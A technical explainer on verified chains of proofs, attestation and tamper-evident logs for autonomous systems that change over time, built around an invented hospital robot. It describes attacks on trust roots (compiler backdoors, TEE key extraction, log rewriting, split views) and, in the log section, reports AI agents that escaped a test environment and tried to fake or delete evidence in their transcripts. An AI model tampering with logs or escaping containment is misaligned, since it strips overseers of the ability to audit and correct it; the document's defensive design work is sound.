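# Verified chains of proofs and logs for autonomous systems that change over time

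## What a verified chain is and what it can establish

A verified chain is a method for carrying trust in an autonomous system from its first version to its later ones. It begins with a trust root, which is a key, device, program or proof checker that people accept on grounds outside the chain. An action, log entry or update can then join the chain only if it comes with evidence that the existing chain can check. Each addition, together with its evidence, is called a link. Most of the components are old and come from secure booting, tamper-evident logs, remote attestation and formal verification. It is harder to make them work together for years on a machine whose software keeps changing.

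In an invented example, a hospital robot carries medicines and linen between wards. A neural network, the planner, picks its route and speed. Nobody can predict the planner's output exactly, so the builders put a small program called a speed filter between the planner and the motors. The filter must keep the robot below 1 metre per second whenever a person is within 2 metres. Before version 1 went into service, engineers proved that the filter respects this limit and confirmed that the robot was running that filter. Version 2 had a new distance sensor and a filter changed to suit it. Version 3, installed last night, has a planner retrained on the robot's own journeys and a filter that an automatic tool rewrote to run faster. The engineers' report on version 1 is still correct, but the robot no longer runs the filter it describes.

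The hospital could repeat the whole inspection for every version, which might be manageable with two updates a year but probably not with weekly retraining. Even a perfect inspection of version 3 would not show what version 2 did while it was in use. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on open licences for advanced AI, states the general requirement that a system that modifies itself must keep the property that made it verifiable. The paper calls this a research target and considers it far from obvious that any proposed architecture for artificial general intelligence meets it. The robot is an easier case because only the small filter has to keep its property, and the planner can change without restriction.

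### Hashes, signatures, attestation and proof

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, often 32 bytes long however large the data are. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies a family of functions that produce hashes. NIST calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. Any change to the data will almost certainly change the hash, so anyone who has the 32-byte hash of the version 1 filter can recognise that exact program again. A hash of software taken before it runs is called a measurement.

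To use digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signer's signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, by Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed. However, a valid signature strictly shows only that someone used the private key, so a thief who has the chief engineer's key can produce valid signatures in the chief engineer's name.

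Attestation is a signed statement, usually by hardware, of which software a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) divides the work among three roles. An attester (the robot) produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy, and a relying party (the hospital) uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. A program's measurement normally comes from code that runs before it, not from the program itself. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it.

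The last tool is machine-checked proof. Someone writes a precise statement, the specification, and a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, and the result does not depend on the honesty of whatever produced the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) build their case for AI safety on this asymmetry in *Provably safe systems*. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude, as a four-page note and seventeen million lines for the proof checker Lean. Within a day, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), dozens of people had rebuilt it and several independently written checkers had accepted it. No one could have read all seventeen million lines in that time, but people did have to read the statement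 and the definitions behind it.

### The argument by induction

The reasoning that holds a chain together is mathematical induction, and the clearest early statement of it concerns the start-up of a personal computer. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, divided the process into levels, from a small piece of trusted code at level 0 up to the operating system at level 4. In the ideal case,

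$$I_0 = \text{True}, \qquad I_{i+1} = I_i \wedge V_i(L_{i+1}).$$

Here $I_i$ is true if level $i$ is intact, $L_{i+1}$ is the code of the next level, and $V_i$ is a function that hashes that code and compares the result with a stored signature. (The formula for a real IBM PC is messier, with a term for each expansion card.) The subscript on $V$ shows that the function that checks level $i+1$ belongs to level $i$. If level $i$ is corrupt, its check of the next level is worthless, so the formula joins the two conditions with "and".

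The same argument works when the levels are successive versions of a system. Let $S_0$ be the root state, $S_1, S_2, \dots$ the states after successive links, and $P$ the property that every state should have.

- Base case: $P(S_0)$ holds, and people have established this by means outside the chain.
- Step: if $P(S_k)$ holds, and the check in force at $S_k$ accepts the evidence for $S_{k+1}$, then $P(S_{k+1})$ holds.

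$P$ therefore holds in every accepted state. A property that is true at the start and preserved by every permitted step is called an invariant.

For the robot, $P$ has to require both that the filter keeps the speed limit and that the update routine accepts a new version only with sound evidence that the new version also satisfies $P$. If $P$ covered only the filter, version 2 could satisfy it with a perfect filter and an update routine that accepts any file, and version 3 could then break the limit. Most of the difficulty in updating a chain comes from the requirement on the update routine.

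One unverified step breaks the chain of trust for every later step. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proves a version of this for AI agents that pass work to one another. If nobody can verify what one agent in the middle did, nobody can trace any later output back to the human at the start, even if every later agent passes its own check. In the hospital, if a technician installs version 2 without a check, its approval of version 3 establishes nothing, even if version 3's paperwork is flawless. Someone then has to re-establish trust from outside the chain, and Zhou lists human review and hardware attestation among the options. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which the proof for each step includes a check of the proof before it. After one failure, the system cannot produce a valid proof for any later step, so it needs a rule for halting safely.

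### What the argument assumes

The induction is valid, but its conclusion is only as good as four assumptions.

A verified chain depends on a sound root. Arbaugh and colleagues assume that no attacker has replaced the motherboard, the processor or part of the start-up code, and their chain could not detect such a replacement. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. A chain can only carry forward whatever trustworthiness its root has.

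The check must also be sound, meaning that it never accepts bad evidence. Lean's core, its kernel, is small and heavily used, but it still needed two soundness fixes in July 2026. Version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model, and six days later version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026) fixed another. Either bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains in its account of such bugs. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports three more that AI testing found before version 4.34.0. Lean's developers fixed all five, but a chain that had accepted a link because of one of these bugs would still contain that link.

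A proof checker also takes the specification as given. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI to write Lean proofs in statistics, describes a successful proof of a wrongly formalised statement as the most dangerous failure it encountered. Three wrong statements passed several rounds of the AI's own review before a human constructed counterexamples. For physical machines, a further problem is that a safety proof applies only to a model of the machine. The robot's filter may be proven to slow the robot whenever the sensor reports a person within 2 metres. If the sensor misses a child behind a linen trolley, the robot continues at full speed even though the proof is correct.

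Finally, nothing may act outside the chain. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls its form of this assumption effect exclusivity. The paper treats an AI model as a source of arbitrary requests and proves, with a base case and a step, that the software around it lets through only what a policy allows. The proof holds however capable or hostile the model is, and the same reasoning lets the hospital leave the planner unverified. But the proof covers only the effects that pass through that software. If the robot has a maintenance port that drives the motors directly, it doesn't cover commands sent through the port. Logs have the same weakness because, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) observes, no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded.

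The trusted base is everything that has to work for the guarantee to hold, and it is usually larger than the root. Moon and Varshney's trusted base includes the policy, the proof tool and its compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the claim that all real effects pass through the interface. The approach is attractive mainly because the trusted base does not include the AI model.

### Who approved it, what ran, and what holds

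A link can carry a signature, an attestation, a proof, or some mixture of them, and people easily confuse the three because they all use cryptography. Suppose the hospital's safety office receives three items. The first is a release file for version 3 with the chief engineer's valid signature, but nobody has proved anything about the program, and the robot may not be running it. The second is an attestation from the robot's security chip, which correctly reports that the robot is running a developer's test build, but nobody has approved that build or proved anything about it. The third is a machine-checked proof that a contractor's draft of a new filter keeps the speed limit, but nobody has approved the draft, and no robot is running it.

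A signature shows who approved something, an attestation shows what ran, and a proof shows that a property holds. An attestation also contains a signature, but the chip's signature certifies a measurement and doesn't indicate approval. Zhou describes an attack that exploits this difference, in which a compromised agent with a valid certificate runs a different model, signs the output, and passes every signature check. Conversely, an attestation can accurately report software that nobody authorised.

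The word "proof" can also refer to cryptographic evidence that a computer executed a given program correctly. *Proof of Execution* (2026) groups systems that produce such proofs with hardware attestation when it compares its own method with others. That grouping is right for the robot, because a proof that the filter ran exactly as written is evidence only about what ran. The proof would still be valid if the filter contained the wrong limit.

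The safety office needs the engineer's signature, the chip's report and the proof to refer to the same program, and a hash links them. The engineer signs the hash of the release, the chip reports the hash of what is running, and the two should match. The proof is harder to link to the hash, because people usually prove things about source code, while the chip measures the compiled program. Unless someone has also verified the compiler, it becomes part of the trusted base.

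### When the checks are imperfect

Suppose the chain wrongly accepts each link with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ links are sound is then

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 37%. Even if each check is right 99.9% of the time, a chain of a thousand links is more likely broken than whole, and the probability that it is whole drops below 50% at link 693. To be 99% sure of all thousand links, the hospital would need $p$ to be about 1 in 100,000. The time it takes to reach a thousand links depends on what counts as a link, from 17 minutes for log entries made once a second to 19 years for weekly updates.

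It is also hard to know that $p$ is so small. Zhou uses the same formula in reverse to show, with 99% confidence, that a substituted AI model that passes $n$ independent tests behaves differently at most $1 - 0.01^{1/n}$ of the time, which is 4.5% for 100 tests. By the same formula, showing that a check errs less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 4,600 trials without an error, and showing that it errs less than once in 100,000 takes about 460,000. The trials would also have to resemble the links in the real chain, and an attacker will make sure that those links are different.

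The 37% figure assumes that errors in different links are independent, which is the weakest part of the calculation. If we know only that each of a thousand links has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad, the probability that all of them are sound could be anywhere from zero to 99.9%. It is zero if exactly one link is bad every time, and 99.9% if errors always occur together, as when a single bug in the checker spoils either every link or none.

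Shared errors do the most harm where designers rely on a second checker. Suppose two checkers examine every link, each with $p = 0.001$. If their errors are independent, both miss a bad link only once in a million, and the thousand-link chain is sound with probability 99.9%. If they always miss the same links, that probability is 37%, the same as with one checker.

When AI models do the reviewing, the evidence suggests that their errors are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on a set of labelling questions and found them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Choosing better models may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are both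 wrong.

Conventional software has shared errors too. The security firm OtterSec (2026) found the same class of bug in all six cryptographic proof systems it discusses. These systems replace a verifier's random questions with a hash that should cover everything exchanged so far. Each system left some value out, so a dishonest prover could compute the question first and then choose that value to fit.

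An attacker can write a single proof that exploits unrelated bugs in separate checkers. Lean's users can run a separately written checker, nanoda, which did not have the bug that Lean version 4.32.2 fixed. But nanoda had a different bug at the time, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that one proof could exploit both. Lean's developers responded by promising more independent checkers. These should help against accidents and require an attacker to find more bugs, but they do not justify multiplying the checkers' error rates together when an attacker writes the proof.

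## Choosing and checking the starting root

The first link in a chain has no earlier link to support it, so people have to choose the trust root and inspect it themselves. There are four main candidates.

| Candidate | What people must trust | How they can inspect it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key held by people | The key holders, the computer that made the key, and its random numbers | Watch the ceremony, read the script, compare the public key's hash afterwards | Theft, loss, collusion, or a key that someone can guess |
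| Code fixed in hardware | The chip's designer and factory | Read the source, and read the code back from sample chips | A bug lasts as long as the chip |
| Security chip or protected processor area | The maker's silicon, firmware and certificate keys | Check certificates, security bulletins and outside tests | Someone forges its reports |
| Small proof checker | Its logic and code, and the compiler and computer underneath | Read it, and run it beside independently written checkers | It accepts a false proof |

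Most systems need more than one of these, because a signature, an attestation and a proof each establish something different.

People often create an important root key in a witnessed ceremony. A small group generates the key on a computer with no network connection, following a published script while outsiders watch. They may also split control of the private key so that several of them must cooperate to sign anything. Witnesses can confirm that the group followed the script, but they can't see whether the numbers the computer generated were random. Bryant (2026), in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, describes a defect in AMD's Zen 5 processors. (Bryant works for Intel, AMD's main rival, but an engineer at Meta found the defect.) Under heavy load, an instruction that supplies random numbers could return zeros and still signal success. A key made from those zeros would look normal to everyone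 in the room, but an attacker could guess it. A careful group therefore mixes in randomness from a second source, such as dice.

The first stage of start-up often sits in a chip's read-only memory because nobody can alter code there after manufacture. This also means the manufacturer can't repair flaws in it. A laboratory can read the code back from a few sample chips, but the hospital would still have to assume that the chip in its own robot matches them.

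A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that holds keys and records what software a machine has started. Some TPMs are separate chips and others are firmware inside the main processor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of the main processor that runs whole programs and encrypts their memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from the party that secures it, such as Intel, and from the party that controls the data. The robot might carry a TPM, while the hospital retrains the planner in a TEE on a rented server.

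Owners can inspect very little of what they have to trust. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a user of AMD's server TEE has to trust the factory, AMD's handling of its root keys, the security processor's firmware, and the company that physically hosts the machine.

Buying from two makers doesn't fully spread this trust, because their TPMs can share the same flaw. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes two flaws in reference code for TPMs that someone with privileged access to a machine could use to forge attestations. It lists both AMD and Intel as affected. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) traces one of the flaws to every revision of the code up to the 2025 version. If the hospital had demanded matching reports from an AMD TPM and an Intel one, the same flaw could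 have helped an attacker forge both. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists processors for embedded devices, which a robot might use, among the products that need new firmware.

A small proof checker is the easiest candidate to inspect, because people can read all of it. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness, down to the machine code. Users must still trust the formal definitions of the logic and of the input format, the model of the processor and its surroundings, and the theorem prover HOL4, which checked the proofs. (The self-verifying prover Milawa also starts from a small core that people can read.)

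### Measured boot

In measured boot, each stage of start-up hashes the next stage before running it and hands the hash to the TPM. The TPM keeps a register that software can't write to directly. Software can only extend it, by the rule

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $m$ is the new measurement, and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The register returns to its starting value, $r_0$, only when the machine restarts.

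Suppose the robot starts in three stages, a bootloader $B$, an operating system $O$ and the speed filter $F$.

1. Code in read-only memory hashes $B$, extends the register to $r_1 = H(r_0 \,\|\, H(B))$, and starts $B$.
2. $B$ hashes $O$, extends the register to $r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, H(O))$, and starts $O$.
3. $O$ hashes $F$, extends the register to $r_3 = H(r_2 \,\|\, H(F))$, and starts $F$.
4. The hospital's verifier sends the robot a fresh random number. The TPM signs that number together with $r_3$, and the robot returns the signed report with a list of the three measurements.
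5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recomputes $r_3$ from the list, and compares each measurement with the value it expects.

Now suppose an attacker has replaced the operating system with a changed version, $O'$. The bootloader is still clean and measures $O'$ before starting it, so the register becomes $r_2' = H(r_1 \,\|\, H(O'))$. From then on $O'$ controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurement it likes. To hide the change, it needs a value $x$ for which

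$$H(r_2' \,\|\, x) = r_3.$$

Sending the correct hash of the filter doesn't work, because the new register value also depends on the old one. With a 256-bit hash, the attacker can do no better than make about $2^{256}$ guesses, which would take more than $10^{51}$ years at a billion billion guesses a second. Extending the register several times leaves the same problem at the last step. The attacker could send the verifier a false list, but the list would not reproduce the signed value. Restarting the robot clears the register, but then the bootloader measures $O'$ again.

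All this depends on the code that takes the first measurement, because the TPM stores whatever value software gives it. If that code were corrupt, it could start a changed bootloader while sending the TPM the hash of the clean one. The changed bootloader could then start $O'$ while sending the hash of the clean $O$, so the final register could still equal $r_3$. The first measuring code is therefore part of the trust root, even if the TPM works correctly.

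### What the verifier checks in a report

AMD's server TEE builds its measurement in a similar way, one page of memory at a time. According to Asad and colleagues, each step also includes the page's address, type and permissions, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different result. The finished report is about 1 kilobyte long.

A verifier first checks the signature. Each AMD processor signs with its own key, which it derives from secrets in the chip and from its firmware version. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for the chip's key. The verifier should carry its own copy of AMD's public root key, because someone who controls the network could replace a downloaded copy with a false one. It should also check whether AMD has revoked the chip's certificate.

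A valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. The verifier must also check that the measurement is the expected one, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is no older than the hospital allows. The running program supplies the data in a 64-byte field of the report. If the field contains the verifier's random number, the report is fresh. If it contains the hash of a communication key, the verifier knows the attested program supplied that key and can use it to talk to the program.

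A report of this kind covers only the code that the processor measured at launch. If the planner's neural network loads from disk later, its weights don't appear in the measurement unless an earlier stage hashes them. The measurement also doesn't change if an attacker exploits a bug in the operating system after launch.

### Secure boot

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage and starts it only if the signature is valid, whereas measured boot doesn't stop anything from running. Arbaugh and colleagues' start-up chain used secure boot. Intel (2026) lists the two as separate features of its processors, Boot Guard for secure boot and Trusted Execution Technology for a measured launch.

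The difference matters for a machine that moves, because with measured boot alone, the robot could already be driving down a corridor with a changed filter when the verifier detects the change. AMD's TEE has the same gap, and Asad and colleagues describe an optional fix in which the owner signs the expected measurement in advance and the processor won't launch anything that doesn't match.

Secure boot alone has other weaknesses. It accepts any code with a valid signature, including last year's release with a known security hole, and its certificates eventually expire. It also doesn't show a remote verifier which signed version is running. The robot should use secure boot to keep unsigned code out, and measured boot to let the hospital check which code started.

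### Clean source code, corrupted program

The expected measurements come from compiled programs, but people mostly review source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler, which translates source code into a compiled program, can hide an attack that no review of source code will find.

Thompson began with programs that print their own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that too. He then showed that a compiler written in its own language can retain information that no longer appears in its source. To make the C compiler accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v to 11.

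Thompson then used the same trick for an attack. A programmer changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. A second change makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. After one compilation the programmer can delete everything suspicious from the source, and each new compiler built from the clean source will still contain the attack. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

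A corrupted compiler could recognise the robot's speed filter and leave out the check for people within 2 metres. The proof about the filter's source code would still be valid. The attestation would also pass if whoever calculated the expected measurement had used the same compiler.

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler, $T$, to check the suspect compiler, $A$, whose source code is $s_A$. As a control, the tester first compiles $s_A$ with $A$ and confirms that the result is identical to $A$. The tester then compiles $s_A$ with $T$ to get a new compiler, $B_1$. Its bytes will normally differ from $A$'s because $T$ translates differently, but it should behave as the source prescribes. Finally, the tester compiles $s_A$ with $B_1$ to get $B_2$ and compares $B_2$ with $A$, bit for bit. If $A$ is a faithful translation of $s_A$, then $A$ and $B_1$ give the same output, so $B_2$ equals $A$.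 If $A$ contains Thompson's attack, $B_2$ lacks it and the comparison fails.

The test works only if $T$ doesn't contain the same attack, though $T$ can be slow, or malicious in ways that don't affect this result. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output. A match shows that the source describes the program, but the test doesn't detect an attack that is visible in the source. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof and tests on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

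Reproducible builds are a second reply. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. Reproducible Builds reports that in 2026 Debian, a large Linux distribution, made this a requirement for its next release, forky. It's FOSS reports that 98.29% of packages that don't depend on the type of processor pass, and 414 still fail. Reproducible builds reveal when a company's build server has added something to a release, but they don't reveal Thompson's attack when everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because everyone then gets the same corrupted program. They also let the hospital calculate expected measurements for itself and make Wheeler's comparison practical.

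The third reply is to build everything up from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. Linux distributions usually start from existing compiled tools, which GNU Guix puts at about 250 megabytes and considers nearly impossible to audit. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a chain that starts from a 357-byte program, which turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. The project uses it to build a slightly better tool, then a simple C compiler, and eventually GCC and more than 22,000 packages. The first builds still needed a 25-megabyte compiled program to run them, about 73,000 times the size of the starting program. The chain also covered only x86 processors, the family used in most PCs, so a robot with an ARM chip could not have used it.

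All three replies leave the processor unexamined. Thompson had warned that a well-placed bug in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

### Attacks on protected processors

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs in server processors, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to place a device between the processor and its memory. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, including software running outside a TEE. They also recovered a program's signing key from inside the TEE on AMD's newest server processors.

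The hashes and signatures still worked as designed, but the assumption that only a genuine, protected processor could hold the key was wrong. A verifier could therefore accept a valid report about software that had never run in a TEE.

At least one attack has needed only software. Asad and colleagues report that in 2026 researchers extracted the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. The researchers combined several firmware flaws, including one in the start-up code permanently stored in the chip. With the secret, they could forge attestation reports for any firmware version on an affected processor. A patch has since blocked the attack's original entry point.

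In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The makers' position is consistent with their documentation, but Chuang and colleagues found services that used TEEs specifically to avoid trusting whoever had the machine, even though the makers had never promised this protection.

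The weakness is not close to being fixed. It comes from how the processors encrypt memory, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't fix it in current processors. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued an earlier design that resisted such attacks, partly because of its performance.

The practical response has been to check who has the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation report contains no evidence that the machine is in a physically protected place. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, someone could run Google's published cloud firmware at home and get a report that looked like one from a Google data centre. Intel now offers a certificate in which the owner signs the machine's identity number. Sakurai's scheme does the same for chips from several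 makers and added about 5 milliseconds to each check in tests on Intel machines.

These certificates suit a locked data centre better than a hospital corridor. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, but visitors walk past the robot every day. A certificate could show that the hospital owns the robot, but not whether anyone has opened it. The hospital should therefore plan for the theft of a robot's attestation key. If it gives each robot its own key and keeps the key that approves updates elsewhere, one theft doesn't expose the whole fleet.

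### A checklist for accepting a root

1. Write down what the root has to establish and list its whole trusted base.
2. Compare the maker's list of excluded attacks with the place where the machine will actually be.
3. Inspect the root by means that don't depend on it. Get the maker's public key through a second channel, read the proof checker, and test the compiler against an independent one.
4. Calculate the expected measurements from source code before the first attestation report arrives.
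5. Try to make the checks fail, using a changed boot stage, an old report, a debugging build and a false proof.
6. Record who inspected what, in which version, and on what date.
7. Decide what discovery would end trust in the root, and who has the authority to withdraw it.

The history of AMD's microcode updates shows how a weak root can escape notice for years. Several generations of its processors relied on a secret key when they checked whether an update came from AMD. Bryant recounts how Google researchers found that the secret was an example key printed in a NIST publication. They could then create new public keys that the processors would accept as AMD's. The hospital can look for simpler signs that it has accepted a root too easily:

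- The only recorded reason for trusting the root is that it came with the machine.
- The expected measurements came from the robot itself, the first time it started.
- The verifier checks the signature on a report and ignores the contents.
- The verifier downloads the maker's root key each time it needs it.
- Nobody has ever seen the check reject anything.

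## Keeping a log that later readers can check

An attestation report covers the software that a robot started, but not what the robot did afterwards. The hospital needs a log for that, and the log has to convince people who weren't there, such as an investigator who arrives two years after an accident. Whoever stores a file can edit it. Hash chains and Merkle trees let a reader detect such edits, but don't prevent them.

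### Four entries in a hash chain

Suppose the robot writes four entries one night.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:05 | Left the pharmacy, running filter version 3 |
| 2 | 02:16:40 | Person at 1.4 m, speed 1.3 m/s |
| 3 | 02:16:42 | Person at 1.2 m, speed 0.8 m/s |
| 4 | 02:19:10 | Reached ward 6 |

Entry 2 records a breach of the speed limit. The robot links the entries by the same rule that a TPM uses for its register, except that it stores every intermediate value:

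$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, and $c_0$ is a fixed starting value. The last hash, $c_4$, therefore depends on all four entries and on their order.

Now suppose someone changes only the speed in entry 2, to 0.9 m/s. A reader recomputes $c_1$, which matches the stored value. The hash of $c_1$ and the altered entry doesn't match the stored $c_2$, so verification fails at entry 2. If the editor also replaces $c_2$ with the newly computed value, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because $c_3$ was computed from the old $c_2$. Replacing $c_3$ as well moves the failure to entry 4, and if $c_4$ is also replaced, the whole log passes.

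An operator who holds the whole log can rewrite it from any point and leave no mismatch. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured about 48 microseconds to record and chain one entry. At that speed, an operator could rebuild a year of once-a-second entries in 25 minutes. Cutting off the end of the log is easier still, since the remaining entries form a valid chain. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log, the chain exposed the change at every position except the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against.

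Agents, as well as operators, may tamper with a log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation into AI agents at OpenAI that had escaped their test environment. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the agents' own transcripts.

The remedy is to send the latest hash to someone else. Suppose the robot signs $c_4$ together with the number of entries, and the hospital sends this checkpoint to its insurer. If the operator later rewrites entry 2, the new chain will end in a different hash from the one the insurer holds, and the operator can't feasibly make them match. The operator could sign a second checkpoint for the rewritten log, but the insurer would then have valid signatures on two different hashes for the same number of entries, and could show both to a court.

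A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for private logs of this kind, treats entries after the last confirmed checkpoint as no better protected than an ordinary file. With hourly checkpoints, the operator has up to an hour, plus the time the insurer takes to confirm, to invent or alter an entry. An entry's clock time can be false, but the entry can't have been written after the first checkpoint that covers it. If an intruder takes over the robot, earlier checkpoints still protect the entries they cover, but the intruder can write anything in new entries.

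An accurate log can also fail verification, because a hash depends on the exact bytes, not on what they mean. If one program writes a speed as 0.8 and another writes it as 0.80, the hashes differ. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that allows only one encoding of each entry.

### A Merkle tree of eight entries

A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. To check entry 2 against $c_4$, the insurer needs $c_1$ and every entry from 2 onwards. In a log of a billion entries, a check like this could require almost the whole file. A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hashes. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The checkpoint contains the root and the number of entries.

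```
                     R8
             /                \
         N1234                N5678
        /     \              /     \
      N12     N34          N56     N78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4       L5  L6  L7  L8
```

Each leaf is $L_i = H(\texttt{00} \,\|\, e_i)$, and each hash above the leaves is $H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) requires the two different prefixes. Without them, someone could join $L_1$ and $L_2$ and present the result as an entry.

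An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the operator sends the entry, its position, and the hashes $L_4$, $N_{12}$ and $N_{5678}$. The insurer then checks the proof as follows.

1. Hash the entry to get $L_3$.
2. Combine $L_3$ with $L_4$ to get $N_{34}$.
3. Combine $N_{12}$ with $N_{34}$ to get $N_{1234}$.
4. Combine $N_{1234}$ with $N_{5678}$ and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

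The insurer never sees the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose the insurer has a checkpoint from when the log had six entries, whose root was

$$R_6 = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, N_{1234} \,\|\, N_{56}).$$

The log now has eight entries and the root $R_8$. The operator sends $N_{1234}$, $N_{56}$ and $N_{78}$. The insurer combines $N_{1234}$ with $N_{56}$ and checks that the result is $R_6$. It then combines $N_{56}$ with $N_{78}$ to get $N_{5678}$, combines $N_{1234}$ with that, and checks that the result is $R_8$. Both calculations use the same $N_{1234}$ and $N_{56}$, which cover the first six entries. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, no single value of $N_{1234}$ would give both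 roots. According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof of this kind needs at most one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, which is 31 hashes for a billion entries.

### Different logs for different readers

Suppose the robot's manufacturer and a safety regulator both follow the log. The operator wants the manufacturer to fix the speeding fault but doesn't want the regulator to hear about it. So the operator keeps two logs that are identical through entry 1. Entry 2 gives the speed as 1.3 m/s in the manufacturer's copy and 0.9 m/s in the regulator's. Each reader receives properly signed checkpoints, and every inclusion and consistency proof passes.

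A log can show different copies to different readers, which is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can evade their auditing this way, and they leave the remedy to other work. Checking one copy more carefully doesn't help, because each copy is valid on its own. In their fork tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected none of the forks using the chain and the tree alone, but detected all of them when they compared the roots with copies published elsewhere.

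The manufacturer and the regulator would discover the split as soon as they compared checkpoints, but they may not know of each other. An outside party called a witness can routinely compare checkpoints instead. In the procedure described in Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, the witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed for each log and signs a new one only if it receives a valid consistency proof between the two. Once a witness has signed the manufacturer's version, it won't sign the regulator's, because no consistency proof connects them. The *tlog cosignature* specification defines a common format for these signatures, so readers can require signatures from several witnesses before they accept an inclusion proof.

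One signature shows only that one witness has seen no conflict. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses and every reader requires $q$ signatures. An operator with two conflicting versions of the log needs $q$ signatures on each, so at least $2q - n$ witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a quorum of two, the operator can give one version to two witnesses and the other version to two more, without corrupting any of them. With a quorum of three, the operator must corrupt at least one witness, and with a quorum of four, at least three. However, a quorum of four also means that the log stalls whenever two witnesses are out of service.

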